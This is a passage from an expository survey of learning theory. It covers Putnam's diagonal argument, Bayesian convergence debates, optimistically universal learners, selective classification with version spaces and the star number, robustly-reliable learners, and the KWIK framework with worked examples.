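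The mixture is not itself a usable method in this sense. No program can list all the programs that assign probabilities properly, because no general procedure can tell whether a given program will always finish its calculation. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by admitting programs that only approximate their probabilities from below and may never finish. A program can list these, and their mixture can be approximated from below in the same way. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, which a program can compute only in the limit. It can print a series of estimates that settle on the right value, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Solomonoff's predictor is therefore like Gold's learner even before it sees any data, since whoever runs the calculation can't tell when it is good enough.

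Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the weights do too. Defenders answer that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this answer does not help anyone who has to use a computable approximation, because no such approximation has the same long-run behaviour as Solomonoff's predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

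Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no learning machine can be both universal and computable. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a learning machine. He required that the machine eventually learn every pattern that a program can generate, and that it be a program itself.

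For any given machine, the proof builds a stream that defeats it. If the machine gives a 1 a probability above one half, the next bit is a 0. Otherwise the next bit is a 1, so the machine never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. The stream is still computable, because the machine is a program that can be run to find each next bit.

For example, after *n* bits of which *k* were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another 1 at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In the stream that defeats it, each bit is the one the rule gives the lower probability, or a 1 if the two are tied. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The bits keep alternating forever, giving the simple pattern 101010….

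Another machine can easily learn this pattern without losing anything the old one could learn. Belot describes the construction in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) for machines that predict a definite bit. The new machine combines the old predictor with one that learns the pattern. It follows one until that one makes a mistake, then switches to the other until that one makes a mistake, and so on. If either predictor eventually stops making mistakes on a stream, so does the combination. But the new machine also fails on some stream, so it can be improved in the same way, and no machine is the best.

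In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks whether a simple computable predictor could at least learn to predict a large set of simple sequences. Putnam's construction limits this too. The program for the sequence that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. A computable predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must therefore be at least about *n* bits long.

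Carnap did not think all computable patterns mattered. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam held that scientists could establish it with their existing methods, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam also believed that scientists escape his argument by proposing theories. In his account, they accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data, and this method will find any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes.

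Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, objects that this compares a framework with a specific method. A Bayesian could also wait for people to propose hypotheses. If a program proposes them instead, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument defeats it too. Sterkenburg seems right. Putnam's scientists do no better than a machine unless no machine could match their supply of ideas, and Putnam does not prove that.

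### How common is failure?

Putnam's proof produces one stream on which a machine fails. Belot asks how many such streams there are. In his simplest case, a predictor names the next bit and succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Any finite string can continue with the bits the predictor names, so that it is always right from then on, or with the opposite bits, so that it is always wrong. So no finite amount of data can settle whether the predictor will succeed.

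Each finite string has only one continuation on which the predictor is right from then on. Since finite strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the streams on which it succeeds form a countable set. The streams on which it fails form an uncountable set, which is a larger infinity.

A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share falls to zero. Both the successes and the failures are then uncountable, so comparing them requires a finer notion of size. One such notion uses a game in which two players take turns adding one or more bits to a string. Player I tries to make the resulting infinite string belong to a certain set, and Player II tries to keep it out. Mathematicians call the set meagre, or small in this sense, if Player II has a winning strategy. The set of streams that the predictor learns is meagre because Player II can add enough wrongly predicted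 bits on every turn to bring the share of mistakes up to one half, which keeps the share from falling to zero.

Belot proves similar results for forecasters that give probabilities, and for computable learners that face only computable data. Unlike Wolpert's averages, these results do not require assigning probabilities to the possible worlds, but they rely on a notion of rarity that can conflict with probability. If a fair coin produces the stream, the share of 1s will approach one half with probability 1. Yet the streams for which this happens are meagre, because Player II can always add enough 1s to raise their share of the string to 90 per cent. A meagre set of successes is therefore not evidence that success is unlikely.

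In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot turned this conflict into an objection to Bayesians. A standard theorem implies that a Bayesian gives probability 1 to her opinion about a stream converging to the truth as she sees more of it. Belot argued that, for open-minded Bayesians and some natural questions, the streams on which their opinions converge to the truth form a meagre set.

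Suppose she asks whether the stream contains only finitely many 1s. She gives this a probability of one half, spread so that every such stream has a positive probability, and gives the other half to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates the stream. A long run of 0s makes her nearly certain that the 1s have stopped, and a long stretch that looks like coin flips makes her nearly certain that they haven't. If the stream keeps alternating between long enough stretches of the two kinds, her opinion swings back and forth forever. She gives the set of all such streams a probability of zero. But Player II can produce one by adding a stretch of each kind on every turn, so such streams are typical in Belot's sense.

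Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the convergence theorem depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, have rejected this rule. Without it, a person may be certain that someone will pick a whole number and still give every particular number a probability of zero. Suppose a source flips a fair coin until a time picked in this way and prints zeros from then on. For any finite stretch of data, this person is certain that the switch comes later, so she expects the stretch to look exactly like coin flips. If she divides her belief equally between this source and a coin that never stops, she will stay at one half whatever she sees, and she can foresee that she will never find out which source she has.

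Elga's reply shows that Bayesians can be humble, but only if they give up a rule that much of probability theory relies on. A Bayesian who keeps the rule cannot use her certainty to tell whether she will succeed. A probability of 1 does not change as data come in, so she is just as certain of converging on data streams where she fails as on those where she succeeds.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

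Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, looks for learners that assume only that learning is possible, which anyone trying to learn must already assume. The inputs may come from any random process, with any dependence between them, and the target may be any function that meets a technical condition. A learner is universally consistent under a source of inputs if, for every target function, its long-run average error goes to zero with probability 1. It is optimistically universal if it is universally consistent under every source for which some learner is. So if an optimistically universal learner fails for some target under a source, no other learner succeeds for every target under that source.

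This does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because there is no upper bound on how many examples the learner may need. For any fixed number of examples, the learner will still fail on some target.

Whether an optimistically universal learner exists depends on what data the learner can use. Hanneke proves that none exists if the learner must stop adjusting after a training period, at least for large input spaces such as the real numbers. One does exist if the learner can keep adjusting to new inputs without seeing their labels. Hanneke leaves the question open for online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each prediction.

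Online learners, which keep receiving labels, can cope with more sources than learners whose labels stop after a training period. Suppose the source produces one input once, a new one twice, another new one four times, and keeps doubling. An online learner that memorises labels makes at most one mistake on each new input, so at most ten in the first 1,023 rounds. If the labels stop after a training period, every later stretch repeats one input whose label the learner has never seen, and each stretch is longer than all the previous ones together.

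Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, settled the online case by modifying the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest earlier one. The original rule is not optimistically universal, because under some sources a few bad examples serve as the nearest neighbour again and again and cause a mistake each time. Blanchard's rule deletes an example once it has been used twice, which makes it optimistically universal. He also showed that a source allows online learning exactly when, for every division of the input space into countably many regions, the number of regions visited grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The two results answered questions for which Hanneke had offered prizes of $5,000 and $1,000.

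Restricting the targets makes more sources learnable, but it can also rule out a single best learner. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) shows this for thresholds on a line. For every source of inputs, some online learner has an average error that goes to zero whatever the true threshold is, but no single learner achieves this for all sources. Someone learning a substance's melting point from an arbitrary series of temperatures would have to know something about the series to choose the right method.

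A long-run average error of zero also allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rare. This is acceptable only if there is a limit to how much harm one mistake can do. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) considers the case without such a limit and shows that plain memorisation is then optimistically universal. This result is narrow because, as Blanchard notes, the only sources that allow learning for every target in this case are those that produce a finite number of different inputs, so that new inputs eventually stop appearing.

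Hanneke proves that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no consistent test exists for whether a source allows learning in any of his three settings. A test here takes the first *n* inputs and outputs yes or no. It is consistent if, for every source, the probability that its output is correct goes to 1 as *n* grows.

The proof resembles Putnam's. It constructs a source that begins by repeating one input. A source that did this forever would be learnable, so a consistent test must eventually become more likely to answer yes than no. When it does, the source switches to producing a previously unseen input in every round. A source that did this forever would not be learnable, so the test must eventually become more likely to answer no. The source then goes back to repeating one input, and the cycle repeats. If the test stops responding to the switches, the source continues its current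 pattern forever, and the test fails on it. If the test always responds, its answers never settle. In a finite input space, every source is learnable, so a test that always answers yes is consistent.

This result is stronger than the observation that Gold's learner cannot detect when it has finished. Gold's learner does eventually reach the right answer, but no test of learnability is guaranteed to do even that.

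## Answering only where every surviving hypothesis agrees

When the hypothesis class is narrow enough, a learner can tell for each new input whether the data determine its label. As in the melting-point example, the learner sees each labelled example and discards the hypotheses that disagree with its label. The remaining hypotheses are called the version space. The learner answers on a new input if they all agree, and abstains otherwise.

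Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces in 1977. A learner doesn't have to list every hypothesis in a version space. For thresholds, for example, it needs only the lowest and highest that fit the training examples. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a way to avoid storing the version space at all. The learner adds the new input to its training examples, first with one label and then with the other, and each time looks for a hypothesis that fits the enlarged set. It abstains if both searches succeed, and if only one does, it outputs that label. For linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, each search checks whether such a boundary can separate two sets of points, a standard problem with fast algorithms.

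If the setting is realizable and the labels are accurate, the learner never discards the target function. Whenever all the surviving hypotheses give the same label, the target function gives it too, so the answer is correct. This holds for any sequence of inputs.

No other reliable learner can answer on more inputs. Suppose one answered on an input where two surviving hypotheses disagree. One of the two contradicts that answer. If that hypothesis were the target function, the training data would be the same, so the learner would give the same answer and be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener complete the argument for i.i.d. data by constructing a distribution that gives positive probability to the training inputs and the disputed input, so that this error could occur.

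A learner can therefore answer more often only with more data, a smaller hypothesis class or a weaker guarantee, not with a better algorithm. A common but cruder rule for linear classifiers is to abstain near the decision boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener got better results from this rule by letting it abstain only where the surviving hypotheses disagree, since answers elsewhere can't be wrong.

### Thresholds, intervals and single points

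Suppose the learner has to find a threshold on the line from 0 to 1, and all inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, uniform or otherwise. After *n* training examples, the chance that it abstains on a new input is at most 2/(*n* + 1), or 2 per cent for 99 examples. The learner abstains only if no training example lies between the new input and the true threshold, so the new input must be the closest of all *n* + 1 inputs to the threshold on its own side. At most two inputs can be, one on each side, and each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the new one.

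Intervals are much harder. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously only within one band of speeds, and engineers have tested many speeds without finding the band. For any untested speed, a narrow band containing it would fit all the tests, and so would a band somewhere else. These hypotheses disagree about whether that speed is dangerous, so the learner must abstain on every untested speed, however many negative examples it has.

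If the band accounts for a share *p* of the speeds at which the machine runs, *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in 10,000, 1,000 tests all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. In that case, a reliable learner could not answer for any new speed, even though a learner that always answered "safe" would be right on 99.99 per cent of inputs. If at least one test finds a dangerous speed, only the gaps around the two ends of the band remain in doubt. By the same argument as for thresholds, these gaps add at most 4/(*n* + 1) to the expected share of abstentions.

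VC dimension doesn't explain the difference between intervals, which have dimension 2, and thresholds, which have dimension 1. The class of rules under which at most one input is positive also has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it labels two inputs positive. Yet after any number of negative examples, each unseen input could still be the positive one, so the learner has to abstain on all of them.

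The star number captures what the VC dimension misses. It is defined by taking one hypothesis as the centre and looking for a set of inputs such that, for each input, some other hypothesis in the class differs from the centre on that input and on no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set over all choices of centre. For thresholds it is 2, because only the nearest input on each side of a threshold can change label without another input changing too. For intervals and for single points it is infinite.

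The argument about *n* + 1 inputs extends to any class with star number *s*. The learner abstains on the new input only if some hypothesis agrees with the target function on all the other inputs and disagrees on this one. This can be true of at most *s* of the *n* + 1 inputs, so the expected share of abstentions is at most *s*/(*n* + 1). *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proves that, for every distribution, the share is at most a constant times (*s* + ln(1/δ))/*n* with probability 1 − δ. When the star number is infinite, no guarantee that abstentions are rare can hold for every distribution. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that the star number is infinite for most classes of interest.

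Finite classes always have a finite star number, but it can be almost as large as the class. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a learner given *n* examples abstains on at most a fraction (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n* of inputs, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The corresponding PAC bound on errors has ln|H| in place of |H| ln 2. A PAC proof only has to rule out each bad hypothesis, but this one has to rule out every set of hypotheses whose members disagree too often, and a class has 2^|H| subsets. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, an ordinary learner errs on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs, while the reliable learner may abstain on up to 7 per cent. With a million hypotheses, the PAC bound is still below 0.2 per cent, but the bound on abstentions exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no bound based only on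 |H| can be much better, using the class of single points, where each negative example eliminates just one hypothesis.

### A model abandoned and revived

Rivest and Sloan kept the number of hypotheses small with the help of a teacher. Their example is a rule for who counts as a tax dependent, which combines conditions on support, age, income and kinship. There are far too many rules of that complexity to search, so the teacher gives a separate lesson on each simple piece, such as "under 19 or in college". Each piece joins two conditions, which may be earlier pieces, so the number of candidates stays manageable. For each piece, the learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples. In later lessons it uses an example only if the surviving candidates for each earlier piece agree on it, which prevents doubt about one piece from causing mistakes in the next. The final program is reliable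 and useful, but someone has to know how to break the concept into pieces, and must label examples of each.

Without such a teacher, a reliable learner can fail even on simple classes. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite number of examples is enough for rectangles. Positive examples, which solved the problem for intervals, don't help here. Suppose the true rectangle is the square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and every negative example lies on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). For each point on this line, the rectangle that stretches from (0, 0) to that point contains the square and no other point on the line. So any unseen point on the line could be positive, even if the learner knows that every point in the square is positive.

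Kivinen also proved that the number of examples needed for rules of the form "all of these features are present" grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features. Suppose a learner has to find out which of 40 symptoms a diagnosis requires, and the true rule requires all 40. Every patient with exactly 20 symptoms is then a negative example. There are about 138 billion combinations of 20 symptoms. For each one, the rule that requires only those 20 symptoms labels that combination positive and every other combination of 20 negative, so the learner has to see each combination before it can answer on it. A PAC learner needs only 615 examples to get its error below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

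These cases use distributions an adversary might choose, but Kivinen found that learning still takes many examples under the uniform distribution. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) write in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* that researchers had mostly given up the model in favour of PAC learning by the early 1990s.

El-Yaniv and Wiener revived this approach in 2010 under the name "perfect learning", which later became "perfect selective classification". They also added a negative result for linear classifiers in the plane. The inputs lie on two arcs that curve towards each other, like the marks ")(", and the true boundary passes between them. For any new point on an arc, a straight line can cut off that point while leaving all the training examples on their correct sides, because the arc bulges out between neighbouring examples. The learner therefore abstains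 on every new input, even though it has plenty of examples of both labels and the VC dimension is only 3. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) responds to cases like this by setting a fixed penalty for abstaining instead of forbidding errors, and by using unlabelled test data to decide where to abstain.

More ordinary distributions allow some coverage. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, only the few outermost examples of each label affect the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this to show that the share of abstentions is at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*d*²)/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* the number of features. With two features and a million examples, this is 3.6 per cent, ignoring the constant. With ten features, the expression doesn't fall below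 1 until *n* reaches about 10^281.

Weakness in the bound explains only part of this. Hopkins and colleagues show that when inputs are uniform on a ball in *d* dimensions, a reliable learner needs on the order of (1/ε)^((*d*+1)/2) examples to reduce abstentions to a share ε, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on *d*. For ten dimensions and 1 per cent abstention, this formula gives 100 billion.

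The exponent comes from geometry. A flat cut can slice a thin cap off the ball anywhere on its surface. Caps of depth ε have a volume proportional to ε^((*d*+1)/2), and about (1/ε)^((*d*−1)/2) of them fit around the ball without overlapping. If all the examples so far are negative, any cap without an example in it could be the positive region, so a random sample has to be large enough to hit most of the caps. Letting the learner choose which inputs to ask about only reduces the number needed from 100 billion to about a billion, because it still has to ask about a point in each cap.

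Hopkins and colleagues get a much larger improvement by letting the learner also ask which of two inputs lies further towards the positive side. A doctor, for example, might say which of two patients is more ill. Suppose a patient's condition depends on a linear score, input *a* is positive, and *b* scores at least as high as *c*. Then the input *a* + *b* − *c* scores at least as high as *a*, so it must be positive too, even if it lies far outside the region where the labels alone determine the answer. For a broad family of distributions, such comparisons reduce the required number of examples to about *d*/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten dimensions and 1 per cent abstention, *d*/ε is 1,000.

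### The disagreement coefficient

The star number describes the worst case over distributions and target functions. A learner may do much better on a particular problem, and the disagreement coefficient measures how much better. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Hanneke introduced the coefficient in 2007 to study learners that choose which labels to ask for. Many of these learners ask only about inputs on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, which are exactly the inputs on which a reliable learner abstains.

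Let B(*r*) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the target function on at most a share *r* of inputs. Although each of them is nearly right, they may be wrong in different places, so the region where at least two of them disagree can be much larger than *r*. Write DIS(B(*r*)) for this region. The disagreement coefficient is

θ = sup P(DIS(B(*r*)))/*r*,

where P is the probability of the region and the supremum (in effect the largest value) is over all *r* above some small cut-off.

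For thresholds, at most a share *r* of inputs can lie between the true threshold and any other in B(*r*). That threshold can be on either side of the true one, so the region of disagreement has probability at most 2*r*, and θ is at most 2. For intervals, θ depends on how common positive inputs are. If *r* is less than the share *p* of inputs inside the true interval, each end can move in or out by at most a share *r* of inputs, so the ratio of the region's probability to *r* is at most 4. But once *r* exceeds *p*, B(*r*) includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so the region of disagreement covers every input and the ratio is close to 1/*p*. For the machine with one dangerous speed in 10,000, θ is about 10,000.

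The coefficient θ turns a PAC bound into a bound on abstentions. With enough examples, every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most *r* with high probability, so the version space lies inside B(*r*). The learner then abstains on at most a share θ*r* of inputs. When θ is 2, the learner avoids errors by abstaining on at most twice the share of inputs that an ordinary learner's error bound allows it to get wrong. When θ is 10,000, *r* must be below one in a million to guarantee that the learner abstains on less than 1 per cent of inputs.

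*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) proves conversely that if the share of abstentions falls almost as fast as 1/*n*, the disagreement coefficient θ grows no faster than a power of a logarithm. The largest value of θ over all distributions and target functions in the class equals the star number.

The coefficient depends on the unknown target function, so a learner can't calculate it in advance, but it can use its training data to judge whether abstentions will be rare. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider the smallest subset of the training examples that leaves the same version space as the whole set. For thresholds, this subset has at most two members (the readings on either side of the gap), while for intervals with only negative examples it contains every example. Hanneke shows that abstentions are rare whenever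 this subset has stayed small relative to *n*. A learner with a supply of unlabelled inputs from the same distribution can simply count how often it abstains on them, whereas measuring its error rate would require labels.

### Guarding against one kind of error

A reliable learner in effect combines a learner whose "yes" is always right with one whose "no" is always right, and abstains where neither answers. Some uses need only one of these. A spam filter, for example, needs to be right when it labels an email as spam, because deleting a real email may do serious harm, while letting some spam through is a nuisance.

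*Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) studies such one-sided guarantees without assuming that the target function is in the class. The learner's false-positive rate must be at most ε, and its false-negative rate may exceed that of the best hypothesis in the class with no false positives by at most ε. In a second version, the learner avoids both kinds of error but may abstain. The paper gives an algorithm of this kind for linear classifiers.

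Suppose that impurities make a substance solid or liquid at random between 40 and 50 degrees. No single threshold fits the data for long, so a learner that keeps a version space soon has no hypotheses left. The best pair of thresholds classifies the substance as solid below 40 and liquid above 50, and abstains in between. A reliable agnostic learner will do nearly as well as this pair, but its guarantee covers only the average over a fixed distribution. It may be wrong on a share ε of inputs without being able to identify them.

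Valiant's original model forbids wrong "yes" answers and assumes realizability. The learner is given only positive examples, but it can also ask for the label of any input it chooses. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) work out which classes are learnable under these rules, ignoring computing time. They build on a one-sided form of unanimity, in which the learner answers "yes" only where every surviving hypothesis does.

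Without questions, this fails for half-planes (the regions on one side of a straight line). The learner can answer "yes" only inside a polygon around its positive examples, and on an arc like those in El-Yaniv and Wiener's example the polygon misses every new point. Three well-chosen questions are enough to fix this:

1. The learner draws the smallest convex polygon that contains all its positive examples.
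2. At one corner, it extends the two sides that meet there into a wedge, and closes the wedge with a third line to make a triangle around the polygon.
3. It asks for the labels of the triangle's three corners. If all three are positive, the whole triangle must be, because a half-plane that contains three points contains the triangle between them.
4. If any is negative, it tries another corner of the polygon.

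The corner nearest the true boundary always works. The wedge at that corner opens away from the boundary, so the learner can close it into a triangle that lies entirely on the positive side. On the arc, this triangle contains all the new points except those in the few gaps that its sides cut off. Since triangles form a simple class however many examples there are, a triangle that contains all the examples will, with high probability, contain nearly all future positive inputs.

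Hanneke and colleagues extend this method to any number of dimensions and prove a general criterion for finite sets of inputs. A class is learnable exactly when, for every possible set of positive examples, a short series of questions can rule out every hypothesis that labels any of those examples negative. Each question may depend on earlier answers, and "short" means polynomial in the number of features. Without this limit, the learner could ask about every input.

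Some very simple classes fail the test. Suppose that either every input is positive or every input but one is. This class has VC dimension 1, but a positive label rules out an exception only at that input, so the learner can't rule out an exception among the inputs it hasn't asked about. Linear classifiers fail for the same reason when every feature is a yes-or-no feature and the learner can ask only about inputs that exist. The inputs are then the corners of a cube, and a flat cut can separate any one corner from the rest. With 40 features there are about a trillion corners. In ordinary space the learner avoids this problem by asking about points away from the corners, but here such a point might be a patient who has 0.7 of a symptom, which nobody can label.

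### A radius around each answer

In all these models, the learner sees the new input exactly as it is, but in practice a sensor may be slightly off, or an adversary may have altered a photograph to fool the classifier. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines a robustly-reliable learner, which gives a radius η along with each answer. The answer is the correct label of the original input if the target function is in the class and the input the learner sees is less than η away from the original.

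In the first example, the four readings were solid at 10 and 25 degrees and liquid at 60 and 80. If the thermometer shows 15 degrees, the learner answers "solid" with a radius of 10, because the disputed temperatures begin at 25. The substance is certain to be solid if the thermometer is off by less than 10 degrees. At 24 degrees the answer is the same but the radius is only 1, and at 40 the learner abstains. In general, the best possible radius is that of the largest ball around the input that lies inside the agreement region and has a single label throughout. Balcan and colleagues prove that no robustly-reliable learner can guarantee a larger one at any input, with an argument like the one for plain unanimity.

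This is stronger than the usual robustness certificates, which guarantee only that small changes to an input don't change the classifier's output. A classifier that labels everything "cat" would meet that guarantee. The radius also doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs. If the distribution changes, the learner may abstain more often, but its answers remain correct.

An adversary can still eliminate the margin by pushing inputs towards the disputed region. Balcan and colleagues calculate what share of inputs keep a radius of η₂ after an attack of strength η₁. For linear classifiers through the origin, with standardised features from a well-behaved family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the share is at least 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂), less a term that shrinks as training examples accumulate. If η₁ and η₂ are both 0.05, the guaranteed share approaches 80 per cent. It stays below 100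 per cent because inputs close to the true boundary cannot have a large radius, however much data is available.

Balcan and colleagues also allow for wrong labels in the training data. Their learner can keep every hypothesis that gets at most a chosen share of the training data wrong, and answer only where all of these agree. If a faulty reading of "liquid" at 20 degrees is added to the four correct ones, no threshold fits all five, but thresholds above 10 and up to 20, or above 25 and up to 60, make only one mistake. A learner that tolerates one mistake in five keeps the true threshold of 45 and abstains between 10 and 60 degrees instead of between 25 and 60. The guarantee now depends on the tolerance being high enough, since a second faulty reading could eliminate the true threshold.

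A computer finds the radius for a linear classifier by searching for the closest point on which two surviving classifiers disagree. The search can get stuck at a point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall, which would make the reported radius too large. For neural networks, Balcan and colleagues leave open how to run their method efficiently.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) takes a more modest approach, leaving most of the network as it is and applying the unanimity rule to the network's internal representation of each input. The hypotheses are all the final classification steps that fit the labelled examples and whose outputs change only gradually across this representation. If they all give a new input the same label, the system answers with that label, and otherwise it abstains. The guarantee holds only if the true labels also change gradually across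 the representation. If the network places the lynx right beside its labelled dogs, for example, the system would answer "not a cat".

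## Learning one question at a time with the option to say "I don't know"

A reliable learner's answers are correct on any sequence of inputs, but most bounds on how often it abstains require i.i.d. data. A learner that acts on its predictions rarely has such data, because its choices affect which inputs it sees next. For example, a delivery robot that always takes the left corridor gets no data about the right one.

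*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a standard for such learners, called KWIK. An adversary picks the target function from the hypothesis class and then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know", and it sees the true output only after saying "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

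This comes close to what Taylor and colleagues want, a period of questions followed by no significant mistakes. However, a KWIK learner's questions may come late. The adversary can hold back an unfamiliar kind of input until the millionth round, and the learner must then recognise it as unfamiliar.

### Fights, distances and coins

If the class is finite and the outputs are accurate, the unanimity rule meets the standard. Whenever the learner abstains, at least two of the remaining hypotheses give different outputs for the input, so the true output eliminates at least one of them. The target function is never eliminated, so a class of |H| hypotheses allows at most |H| − 1 abstentions.

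Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of its *n* regulars, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from each night's list of customers whether there will be a fight. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to assign the two roles, which is 380 for 20 regulars. The owner then says "I don't know" on at most 379 nights, whereas an owner who only memorised what each group did might have to see all 1,048,576 possible groups.

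With four regulars, A, B, C and D, there are 12 hypotheses. If only A and B come on the first night and a fight breaks out, the instigator must be A or B and the peacemaker must be C or D. The owner can now predict a quiet night if only C and D come. If only A and C come, the four remaining hypotheses give different predictions, so the owner abstains. If a fight breaks out that night too, A is the instigator and D is the peacemaker, and the owner never has to abstain again.

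Some infinite classes are even easier. Suppose a transmitter is buried in a field, and the learner has to predict its distance from any point the adversary names. The first point is (0, 0). The learner abstains and finds out that the distance is 5, so the transmitter is on a circle of radius 5 around that point. The second point is (6, 0), and the distance is again 5. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so the transmitter is at one of these.

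Both locations are equally far from every point on the line through the first two inputs, so the learner can correctly predict a distance of 4 from (3, 0) without knowing which one is right. From (3, 10), the distance is either 6 or 14, so the learner abstains a third time and learns from the answer which location is right. Three abstentions are always enough. If the adversary only picks points on the line, the learner never finds the transmitter, but it still predicts those distances correctly.

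Random outcomes make learning much slower. In the simplest case, the learner has to predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads, and it sees one toss each time it abstains. It abstains until it has seen enough tosses and then predicts the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality implies that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 tosses. Halving ε raises the number to 738, while dividing δ by 100 raises it only to 415.

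The coin learner's guarantee is also weaker than the other two. With probability up to 5 per cent, its estimate is off by more than 0.1, and it then repeats that wrong answer forever. Noise can add far more abstentions in larger problems. For linear functions of *d* variables, *d* abstentions are enough if the outputs are exact. With noisy outputs, Li and colleagues' bound grows like *d*³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. For ten variables and ε = 0.1, *d*³/ε⁴ is ten million.

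KWIK learners can also be combined when it is unclear which of several classes contains the target. Suppose the output is either the distance from an unknown point on a line or a linear function of the input. One learner handles each class, and the combination abstains if either learner does or if their predictions differ. If input 2 gives output 2 and input 8 gives output 4, the distance learner places the unknown point at 4 and predicts 3 for input 1. The linear learner fits a straight line and predicts 5/3. The combination therefore abstains, and if the true output is 3, it permanently drops the linear learner.

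### Why exploration needs it

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the robot knows that the left corridor takes five minutes and guesses that the right one takes six. It will keep turning left and never find out that the right corridor takes two. More data won't correct the guess, because all of it comes from the left corridor. If the robot instead recognises that it doesn't know how long the right corridor takes, it has a reason to try it.

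R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, works on this principle. It divides the world into states and estimates the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. It keeps track of which estimates are accurate, and treats any action whose estimates are not yet accurate as if it led to the highest possible reward. The learner therefore either does nearly as well as possible or tries an unfamiliar action, and it can try unfamiliar actions only a limited number of times.

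Li and colleagues defined KWIK to capture a property that they noticed R-max and several similar algorithms need in their prediction step. In R-max, learning each probability is like learning the bias of a separate coin, and with ten states and four actions there are 400 coins. If the learner divides a 5 per cent chance of failure equally among them, each coin needs 485 tosses instead of 185, so the learner abstains at most 194,000 times. A PAC guarantee would not be enough, because the robot changes the distribution of its inputs whenever it changes its route.

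### The price of never being wrong

Some simple classes are very hard to learn under the KWIK standard. In the earlier diagnosis example, the disease requires some unknown subset of 40 symptoms. A learner that may guess can start with all 40 symptoms on its list and say "no" unless the patient has every symptom on the list. It can go wrong only by saying "no" to a patient who has the disease, and each such mistake removes at least one symptom from the list, so it makes at most 40 mistakes. If a rule can also require that some symptoms are absent, the limit for *n* symptoms is *n* + 1 mistakes.

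A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess. Li and colleagues point out that with *n* symptoms it may have to say "I don't know" at least on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times, which is about a million for 40 symptoms. With the inputs in Kivinen's example, this rises to 138 billion.

Thresholds on the real line have no finite bound. If the substance is solid at 25 degrees and liquid at 60, the adversary asks about 40. Either answer leaves a gap, and the adversary next asks about a temperature inside it. Guessing doesn't help, because an adversary that can foresee the learner's guesses can choose a threshold that makes them all wrong. In the 1980s Nick Littlestone worked out how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that always answers. This number, now called the Littlestone dimension, is infinite for thresholds, even though their VC dimension is 1.

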